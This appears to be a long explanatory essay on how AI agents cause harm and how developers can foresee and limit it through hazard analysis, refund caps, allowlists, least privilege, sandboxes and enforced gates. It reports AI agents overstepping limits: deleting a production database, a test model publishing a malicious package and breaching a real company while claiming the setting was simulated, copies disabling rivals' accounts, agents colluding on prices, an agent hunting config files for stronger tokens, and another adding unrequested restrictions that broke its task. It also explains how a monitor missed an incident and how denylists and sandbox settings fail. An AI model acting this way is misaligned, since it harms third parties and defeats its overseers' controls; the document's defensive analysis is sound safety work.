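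Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says the process did not make the right choice obvious. Restricting the token to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, where it could still have been used to delete the volume. Restricting the types of operation the token allowed would have prevented this.

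When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. In Leveson's terms, it acted on a wrong model of the system. But the agent gave this explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program for managing versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. Like the ban on "destructive" submissions in Philadelphia, the rule covered this case only if the agent interpreted it according to its purpose.

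### A package that left the test

The second chain began in a security test that an outside company had built for Anthropic, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic assessed four such incidents and is most concerned about the one that involved Claude Mythos 5.

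The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Installation often happens automatically, so a package can run on a computer whose owner has never heard of it. One of the fifteen systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security company's database.

Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this, and described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that judgement, saying that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers restarted the model from points within the run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully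 change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

So the false belief explains less than it first seemed to. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic calls its own evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state weak, but "belief" may be the wrong word for a statement that had so little influence on the model's actions.

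The company that built the exercise could have foreseen the open connection, and testing the connection before the run would have revealed it. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Whoever wrote the instructions could also have stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, but none of the four sets of instructions did. It is less certain that this model would have obeyed such a limit. The owners of the fifteen systems could have foreseen that somebody would one day publish a malicious package, and could have held new packages for inspection, but they could hardly have foreseen that the package would come from an AI company's exercise.

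Several parts of the test setup depended on the isolation. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released models have, which is usual in such tests and reasonable if nothing can get out. The sentence about having no internet access would also have been true. Once the connection was open, the safeguards were still missing, and the sentence, now false, gave the model a reason to discount signs that it had reached real systems. Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the record, and it missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. A screen that relies on the agent's account of the situation can repeat the agent's mistake.

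Another of the four incidents was close to a pure feature interaction. The exercise targeted a fictional company whose name was similar to a real company's. The similarity would not have mattered without internet access, but Claude Opus 4.7 had access and found the real company. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

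Newer models might prevent the harm by declining to take the harmful action, but not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

### Steps that each comply

A sequence of actions can cause harm even when each action follows the rules. Suppose a company lets a support agent export up to 100 customer records at a time, because staff often need a small sample. Someone asks the agent for an analysis of all 40,000 customers, and it makes 400 exports of 100 records each. Each export is within the limit, but together they copy the whole customer list out of the database. A daily limit of 500 records would have stopped the agent after the fifth export.

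A running total helps only when the steps add up to something the company thought to count. Suppose one agent saves a list of wholesale prices in a shared folder, as the rules allow. A week later, another agent opens the folder to suppliers so they can download a logo, which the rules also allow. The suppliers can now read the prices. A rule that no folder open to outsiders may contain prices would prevent this harm, which depends on both what the folder contains and who can open it. The company has to check this rule whenever an agent saves a file or changes who has access, because the two steps can come in either order.

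Attackers can exploit the same gap deliberately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by ai.rud.is of the company's second Risk Report, explains that each request in a hacking campaign may look harmless, with the plan visible only when the requests are combined. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by comparing many requests over time. This is one of its reasons for moving to 30-day data retention on its most capable models, which reduces privacy for customers who had arranged for the company to keep none of their data.

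Even a refusal can contribute to a misleading result if nobody knows about it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an experiment in which staff asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but declined to invent new ones. Staff learned that it had declined when they read its notebook three days later. Until then, anyone looking at the results could have concluded that Claude had searched for new methods and found none.

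### Agents that share resources

The Risk Report also describes a case in which one agent's mistake destroyed other people's work. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents. The company found out when one of the new agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Someone who reviewed the old instructions could have foreseen the missing permission checks. A block on turning them off would probably have stopped this sequence of events, and Anthropic has since added one.

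Agents can also harm one another when no single mistake is to blame. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests are sensible for an agent on its own but become harmful when all the others make them too.

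In another experiment, researchers assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Each instruction was legitimate, but the harm came from a conflict between them that whoever assigned the work could have noticed by comparing the three. Across 120 runs per model, copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

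Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. This matters if one copy checks another's work. If each overlooks 5% of harmful actions, both will overlook only 0.25% when their errors are independent, but the full 5% when they always make the same errors. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

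Who can prevent such harm depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner can stop a flood of job requests by limiting how often each agent may ask. Price collusion in a shared market is harder to prevent. When Anthropic's researchers told competing agents to maximise their own profits, the agents began to collude almost immediately if they had a private channel. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. If each agent had belonged to a different seller, a seller checking only its own agent would have seen the ordinary business practice of copying a published price.

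### What collections of incidents can show

Collections of incidents prove that certain chains of events can happen, and reading many of them may reveal recurring links, such as a token with more power than its owner realised. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents and advertises the cases as "alarming", so it has a commercial interest in a high count and a broad definition of damage. This is a reason to check how the company chose the cases, though it doesn't make them false.

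A count of incidents doesn't give a rate unless we also know the number of runs. If the 188 cases came from a million runs, about one run in 5,300 caused damage, and if they came from a billion, about one in 5.3 million. We also can't tell from failures alone which features of a system raise the risk. For example, 80% of the cases might have involved a token with excessive permissions, but this would be no evidence that such tokens raise the risk if 80% of the agents that caused no damage also had them.

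Several entries about one event may also rest on a single account. The report on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database retells Crane's post and states that the deletion wiped out months of data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by an AI system, lists "significant data loss". Both match what Crane knew the day after the deletion, but neither reflects the later recovery. Someone who counted the entries as separate confirmations would be more confident that the data was permanently lost, when it was not.

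Collections also over-represent harm that is easy to notice. Anthropic found its unmonitored agents because one of them deleted jobs and people noticed they were gone. If that agent had only read files it should not have, the company might never have known. Chains that break early are even less likely to appear. The Philadelphia tip stopped at a spam filter and went unnoticed for ten weeks. An action that a person cancels in time is seldom reported publicly, although a report would show which safeguard worked.

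## Listing hazards before deployment

Collections of incidents describe what other people's agents have done, but the developer of a new agent needs to know what this one could do. The developer cannot list every outcome, but can list the kinds of loss people want to avoid and the kinds of command the agent can give, because both are limited in number. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, starts from the losses and works backwards to their possible causes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and explain how each could occur.

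### STPA on a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' messages and issue refunds. The agent can read order records and send refund requests to the shop's payment processor. Staff write the refund policy and can step in.

A *loss* is harm to something that a stakeholder values. Analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. The shop could lose money (L1), a customer could go without money the shop owes (L2), and a stranger could learn a customer's private details (L3). *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, and counts the other people at a meeting as indirect stakeholders. In the paper's example, the agent moves a meeting and, in doing so, tells the user's colleagues about an appointment to treat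 a sexually transmitted disease, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The shop might list four:

- H1: The shop has refunded more on an order than it owes (L1).
- H2: A customer's refund is overdue (L2).
- H3: A refund has gone to someone other than the person who paid (L1, L2).
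- H4: A message to one customer contains another customer's details (L3).

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the definition with a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In Philadelphia, the hazard would have been that an outside body received a false statement from the agent. The spam filter and the detectives' workload are part of the environment, and the analyst assumes the worst about them instead of trying to predict them.

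Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards and avoiding words like "unsafe", which don't specify the condition that people need to prevent. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that refunds on an order must never total more than the shop owes.

The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Each controller sends commands, called *control actions*, to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. Staff set rules for the agent, the agent sends refund requests to the payment company, and the payment company moves the money. The agent also has a *process model*, its picture of the situation, which includes whether the shop has already refunded an order. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a fault. Suppose the payment company replies "accepted" when a request arrives, but the transfer can still fail two days later. If the agent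 gets no feedback about the failure, it will tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the refund will become overdue.

In the third step, analysts ask in what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard. They look for four types of problem.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for refunds | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | The goods are back and the deadline is today, but the agent issues no refund | H2 |
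| The agent gives the command | The agent refunds an order that a staff member has already refunded | H1 |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has received the goods | H1 |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps paying a monthly credit for a fault after the repair | H1 |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Analysts also check any parameters a command has, because a refund can be issued at the right time but for the wrong amount or to the wrong recipient. Each entry describes the real circumstances, such as an earlier refund by a staff member. Analysts examine the agent's beliefs about those circumstances in the next step.

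The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose the agent refunds a customer €80 in the morning, but the order record updates only overnight. The customer writes again that evening. A new copy of the agent, with no memory of the first conversation, checks the record, sees no refund and pays another €80. The shop has paid twice, even though every part worked as designed.

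Analysts also consider how a correct command could be carried out incorrectly. The payment software might resend a request after a slow reply, so that one command produces two payments. For security, they ask how an attacker could cause the same result, for instance with a forged photograph of damaged goods.

The tables grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at going through a checklist of ways a control action can fail. But a tool that helps with the analysis can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, and the hazards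 include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

### Where imagination still matters

Suppose the payment company rejects any refund that would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid. This stops the second €80 refund whether the cause is a copy of the agent with no memory of the first refund, a repeated request, a colleague's earlier refund or something nobody listed. So the shop doesn't need to list every cause, or any of the consequences of losing the money.

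The scenarios are still useful because they show where the check has to be. An instruction to the agent would not stop the repeated request, because the payment software sends it after the agent has finished. The check also allows a full refund for unreturned goods, and preventing that requires the warehouse's records.

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But only the list of types is complete, and someone still has to think of the stakeholders, the control actions and the circumstances in which an action would be wrong.

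A control action is easy to overlook when it takes the form of an ordinary message. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's message and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. An analyst who listed payments as the only commands involving money would have missed this hazard. Adding "promise a refund" to the control actions would bring such cases into the table.

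Analysts can list most of the circumstances that matter for a refund command, because it has one purpose, but not for a command as general as submitting a form. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because a wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state. The developer of a browsing agent can write a constraint that the agent must not send false statements to outsiders, but a program can't check that constraint as easily as it can add up refunds.

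People also find long chains of consequences hard to follow. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) studied four AI products, including a chatbot that imitates a dead person, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Language models playing the participants produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product over 30 runs. When 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise, the experts named fewer risks than the models. The experts' risks were usually less far-reaching, but the experts who rated them thought them more likely. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using models for breadth and people for judgement. The ratings are opinions, so they don't show which list was closer to what will happen.

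### Unknown unsafe scenarios

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for dealing with dangerous situations that nobody has listed. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are cases where a system's specification or performance is inadequate even though nothing has broken (ISO, 2022). The double refund above would fit this definition, although the standard applies to cars and not to shops.

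The standard divides scenarios into four areas. dSPACE, a supplier of vehicle-testing tools, calls them types. The examples here apply the four areas to the refund agent.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1: a customer returns the goods and gets one refund | Area 4: an odd request that the agent happens to handle well |
| Unsafe | Area 2: a customer writes again before the record updates | Area 3: a way to lose money that nobody has found |

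Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios (area 2) by changing the system until the risk is acceptable. They first have to find the unknown ones (area 3). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how software generates layouts for a simulator and flags any in which the navigation system breaks a safety limit. A flagged layout moves from area 3 to area 2. It moves to area 1, the known scenarios that are not hazardous, once engineers have dealt with the problem and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

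No search can show that area 3 is empty, and the standard does not require developers to show it. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must set a criterion for acceptable risk, provide evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets it, and keep monitoring after release. Monitoring can include checking whether their risk estimate at release was right.

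*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several principles for setting the criterion, including that a new system should be at least as good as what it replaces and that the risk should be as low as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the shop chooses the first principle, and its staff get 1 refund in 200 wrong. If the agent handled about 600 randomly chosen cases without an error, the shop could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below 1 in 200, because an agent with that rate would make no mistakes in 600 cases only about 5% of the time.

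This evidence applies only to cases like those in the sample. Fraudsters will look for whatever the agent handles badly, and they may not have been among the 600 customers. The error rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 refunds could still do more damage than the staff if that mistake costs €1 million.

### How well lists anticipate failures

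No published study seems to have counted how many of the failures that occurred after AI agents were deployed had been listed in earlier hazard analyses. For STPA, the closest evidence comes from its own developers. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts sometimes studied a system without knowing it had already had an accident, and that in some of these cases only STPA found the cause, but they give no figures. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Finding more causes is useful, but it does not show how many of them later lead to harm.

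Developers can also start from one of the published taxonomies of AI risk, of which there are at least 74. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that many of the general ones grew out of the need to label past incidents. It is therefore unsurprising that incidents fit them. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents from May to November 2025 into its own taxonomy, and all of them fit, with 81 under "misuse" and 36 under "unreliable outputs".

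*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms in real incidents. It draws on 2,863 risks from model cards, the documents that accompany published AI models, and 967 from a repository of researchers' frameworks. A language model sorted these risks and 869 incidents into the same categories. The technical risks that developers stressed, such as bias and safety problems, accounted for over half of the harms in the incidents. Researchers stressed governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for under 15%. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups had given little attention.

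The comparison is between categories, so it cannot show whether anyone foresaw a particular failure. Many of the incidents are also older than the model cards, which date from July 2024 or earlier. The clearest finding may be that developers seldom wrote anything of their own about risk. Of 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 52,983 contained only the template's default text.

Developers cannot learn what to test from a taxonomy entry alone, even an accurate one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results on leaks of personal data by an early version of GPT-4. When an email address appeared in the model's input, the model revealed it in 0% of trials when given no example of such a leak, 51% when given one and 84% when given three. "Leak of personal data" describes the risk correctly, but a developer who tested only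 without examples would have thought the model safe. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for an auditing company, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize testing, though the figures come from an independent benchmark.

A company could test how well it foresees hazards by storing a dated copy of its hazard analysis before deployment. After each failure, it would ask someone outside the team whether enforcing any constraint in that analysis would have prevented the harm. This test is stricter than asking whether the failure fits a category.

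### What the law asks developers to foresee

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, but not to list every possible risk. The provider must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any further risks that monitoring reveals after the system is on the market. The Act's definition of such misuse includes uses that result from interaction with other AI systems, which is relevant to agents.

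The Act does not specify how much foresight is reasonable. Published incidents probably raise the standard, since a provider can hardly call a false tip to the police unforeseeable after one has been reported in the news. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an ordinary refund agent, regardless of what it could do to the shop's accounts. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major AI regulations predate the widespread use of agents.

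In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to assess and bound risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks for agents and limiting their autonomy and their access to tools and data. This advice depends less on foresight than the European duty, because limiting what an agent can reach also restricts harms nobody foresaw.

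### Approving an agent whose activities nobody can list

In companies, risk assessors often have to judge foreseeable risks. Conventional risk management requires them to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it before it begins. Reid and colleagues observe that assessors cannot do this for a general-purpose agent, because no one can list everything it might do. Many projects therefore never get past the experimental phase. Others go ahead after developers restrict the agent enough for an ordinary assessment, which rules out many of the more flexible uses. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, financial services, online marketplaces and start-ups, but they don't say how many projects stalled.

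Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The agent could submit each plan for approval, so that the assessor judges specific activities instead of the whole agent. Or the company could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more responsibility as evidence of good work accumulates. They acknowledge that the comparison with an apprentice is limited, because nobody can hold an AI system answerable for its actions.

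Assessors could also use STPA to approve an agent by approving its constraints and the means of enforcing them, without approving every activity. For the refund agent, an assessor would only need to confirm that the payment company rejects excessive refunds, that money goes only to the original card, and that similar checks cover the other hazards, without imagining every conversation with a customer. This approach is much less convincing for a browsing agent, because a constraint such as "send no false statements" has no equally reliable check.

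### When to stop listing

Developers can always think of another way to refund an order twice, so a team that keeps listing hazards until it runs out of scenarios may never finish. A better measure of progress is the number of new constraints the team finds, along with new places where something must enforce them. Once the payment company blocks excessive refunds, another double-refund scenario that the same check would stop adds nothing to the list.

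A workable rule is to check every control action against all four types, then stop once two further sessions in a row produce no new constraint and no new place to enforce one. Suppose the first session produces 40 scenarios and 9 constraints, and the second produces 30 scenarios and 2 constraints. If the third and fourth produce 50 more scenarios but no new constraints or enforcement points, the team can stop. The choice of two sessions is a judgement, and a team with more at stake should require more.

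The later sessions should involve different people, because colleagues who think alike will run out of ideas at the same time. A fraud investigator and someone who answers complaints may each know of cases the developers have never seen. Reviewers can also look for gaps in the structure of the list. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal method for building scenarios, partly to find such gaps.

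The rule is safe only if the company can bear the loss from a scenario that everyone missed. If the agent pays refunds from an account that never holds more than €2,000, overpayments that nobody foresaw can cost at most €2,000 before someone refills the account. If the agent can draw on the company's main account, the company should restrict that access before relying on any list. The team should also reopen the analysis when the agent gets a new tool or wider permissions, or when a similar agent elsewhere causes harm that none of the constraints would have prevented.

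## Limiting what the agent can do

An account that holds only €2,000 limits what a refund agent can lose, even in scenarios that nobody imagined. Developers can restrict many of an agent's other actions in the same way, to rule out whole classes of outcome. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file by email, whether through a mistake, fraud or something nobody has thought of. But it could still leak the same file through a web form.

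### A cap on refunds

Suppose a shop lets its agent send at most 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each. The agent can then pay out at most $1,000 a day, even if it misreads the refund policy, a customer deceives it, or an attacker takes full control of it. The total loss also depends on how soon people notice. If staff compare refunds with returned goods once a week, the shop could lose $7,000 before they find the problem.

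The cap should count refunds over the previous 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight instead, the agent can send 20 refunds at 11:59 p.m. and 20 more two minutes later, so the shop can lose $2,000 almost at once. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each has its own count, the shop can lose up to $5,000 a day, so the payment company should apply the cap to the shop's account. The count must also include payments in progress. Otherwise, several copies could check it at the same moment, each find one refund left, and together exceed the cap.

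The $1,000 covers only money that leaves as refunds. The cap does not bound:

- money that the agent promises in a message, which the shop may have to pay, as Air Canada did;
- harm to a customer whose details the agent sends to a stranger;
- discount codes or free replacements, if the agent has tools for issuing them;
- harm to customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

The cap can even harm genuine customers, who have to wait if fraudsters use up the 20 refunds by mid-morning. It also creates work for staff. If the shop owes 40 refunds a day and 10 of them are for more than $50, the agent can pay 20 of the other 30, and staff have to handle the remaining 20. Raising the limit to 30 refunds would halve their work but raise the daily bound to $1,500.

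A daily cap would still let the agent send all 20 refunds to the same wrong person. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a system that gives each task its own budget of actions. A customer's request for one refund would then allow one payment. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast agents act, how often they call tools and how many total resources they use, comparable to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets. They acknowledge that these limits are hard to set. A shop that normally sends 12 refunds a day has some basis for choosing a cap of 20, but the developer of a new browsing agent has no past usage to go on.

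### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

A *denylist* names the actions an agent may not take and allows everything else. It guarantees that the listed commands will not run, but the agent may be able to get the same result with an unlisted command. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists from public software projects and found that 69.0–98.6% of them did not fully block an operation they were meant to block. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

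Denylists can also block harmless work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes rules that kept a coding agent away from part of a research program. In seven weeks of ordinary use, the rules blocked 64 commands. In 54 of these cases, the agent had chained several commands together, and the rules blocked the whole chain because of a single forbidden command.

An *allowlist* names the actions an agent may take and blocks everything else, including tools that nobody has thought of as dangerous. But the agent can still misuse whatever is on the list. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness by generating a list of permitted tools for each task and assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent. On AgentDojo, a set of short office and banking tasks, the lists ruled out 82.7–86.8% of attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon,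 which has longer tasks, they ruled out only 32.4%. The researchers had designed the Toolathlon attacks to use the tools and data that each task required, so an allowlist usually could not block them.

### Credentials, isolation and time

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent, for example, could be allowed to return money to the original card but not to pay anyone else. At PocketOS, a token restricted to changing web domains could not have deleted the storage volume. Least privilege does not prevent harm within the task, such as a refund to a customer who kept the goods.

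It also fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent's login failed partway through a task. The agent then searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

Expiring credentials reduce this risk. A token that works for 15 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it a week later. The time limit does not restrict what the agent does during those 15 minutes, and the token's expiry does not cancel a recurring payment the agent has already set up. Every other credential within the agent's reach has to be limited too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a token that had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, and left a more powerful one in a file the task did not require. Without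 written rules, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used the more powerful token in all five of its runs.

An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, lets an agent act freely on a separate set of files and programs while keeping it away from everything else. If the isolation holds, the agent cannot directly change anything outside, but people can still cause harm there, for example by installing a faulty program that the agent wrote in the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because developers have to configure each new capability and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

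Isolation is also easy to get wrong, as the test in which a model published a malicious package showed. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, notes that listing the permitted internet addresses in Claude Code's sandbox settings blocks nothing by itself. To block other addresses, the developer also has to turn on a strict setting, or an administrator has to lock the list. Dangerous things can also be inside the sandbox. Dhuri ran each agent in a container that could reach only the AI company's service and a local test server, but accidentally left access keys for four AI companies inside, and one agent printed all four. Developers can find some of these faults with what Reid and colleagues call containment testing, in which a person takes the model's place and tries to get out of the sandbox.

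A time limit stops the agent after a set period and, together with a rate limit, caps the number of actions it can take. An agent allowed 10 actions a minute for 15 minutes can take at most 150. Dhuri limited each step to 15 minutes. Only one step reached the limit, and the others took 12 minutes or less. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a limit loose enough for ordinary work would not have prevented this. Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done, and programs it started may keep running unless the limit applies to them too.

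### Why general tools weaken limits

A short allowlist can permit almost anything if one entry is general enough. For example, if a developer allows 20 harmless commands and unrestricted use of Python, the agent can run Python programs that delete files, send data over the internet, make payments with any credential it finds and start most other programs on the computer.

Many people grant this permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule that allowed shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice".

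Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about half of them did, or 24% of all users. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

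In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges individual actions. Auto mode ignores broad permission rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but it still applies narrow ones, such as permission to run a program that tidies up code.

Developers can also remove the general tool. Tiffany and colleagues took the Python tool away from every agent they compared on Toolathlon, which affected only a handful of the 108 tasks. If a task does require Python, developers can run it in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials. The agent can then do any calculation but can damage only the files in the sandbox. A browser is just as general but harder to isolate this way, because it usually needs the internet to be useful.

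### Enforced limits and written instructions

A limit holds regardless of the model's judgement only if something outside the model enforces it, such as the payment company, the operating system or a program that checks tool calls. An instruction such as "never delete customer data" works only if the model follows it, but developers can easily mistake it for an enforced limit because they may get no sign that nothing enforces it.

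Yan studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. One developer had written "Do not run rails credentials", which a permission rule can enforce by blocking that command. Another rule, "Never commit secrets or tokens", has no matching control, because the controls can check commands and file locations but cannot search a file's contents for secrets. Some of these developers may enforce their rules in other ways, such as with a program that scans code before publication.

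Written instructions influence agents. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Enforcing them appears to add to this effect. Dhuri cites a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with an enforced gate, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive before the runs. Three coding agents, with their permission prompts turned off, worked on small programs that gave them a chance to cross one of four boundaries:

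- using a forbidden route to a service after the permitted route refused them;
- running a destructive administrative command;
- following an instruction planted in material they had to read;
- adding an invented outside package that the task did not need.

Each agent worked with no rules file, a rules file that included a rule about the boundary, or a neutral file. Dhuri also built a gate for the first three boundaries, which was a filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no AI model.

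Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five runs, and the gate blocked all 11 boundary-crossing requests. The 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate. In 7 of them, the same kinds of request reached the test server, which refused them in 3 cases.

These counts do not show whether the rules file makes agents less likely to cross a boundary. At the first three boundaries, a script error applied the gate to every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so Dhuri could not measure how often those agents would have succeeded without the gate. Each condition also had only 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance. Dhuri reached no verdict on any of the four hypotheses about boundaries. The test of the study's main hypothesis, that the rules file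 would reduce bugs, was inconclusive because no agent, with or without the file, wrote any real bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for.

The file may have changed one agent's behaviour. OpenCode's more powerful token reached the server in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it, though in one of these the gate blocked an attempt. The file also had an unexpected drawback. It told agents to require a special key for requests that might be repeated, so that a program would not, for example, take a payment twice. Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, added this requirement where the task had not asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents that did these tasks changed by less than 2.5 points.

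The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Dhuri built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance. Dhuri acknowledges that the experiment gives no information about boundaries that a team cannot list.

### Permissions written for each task

A fixed limit has to suit every task an agent might receive. An agent needs a payment tool to handle a refund request, but not to summarize an inbox. Some recent systems therefore write new permissions for each task.

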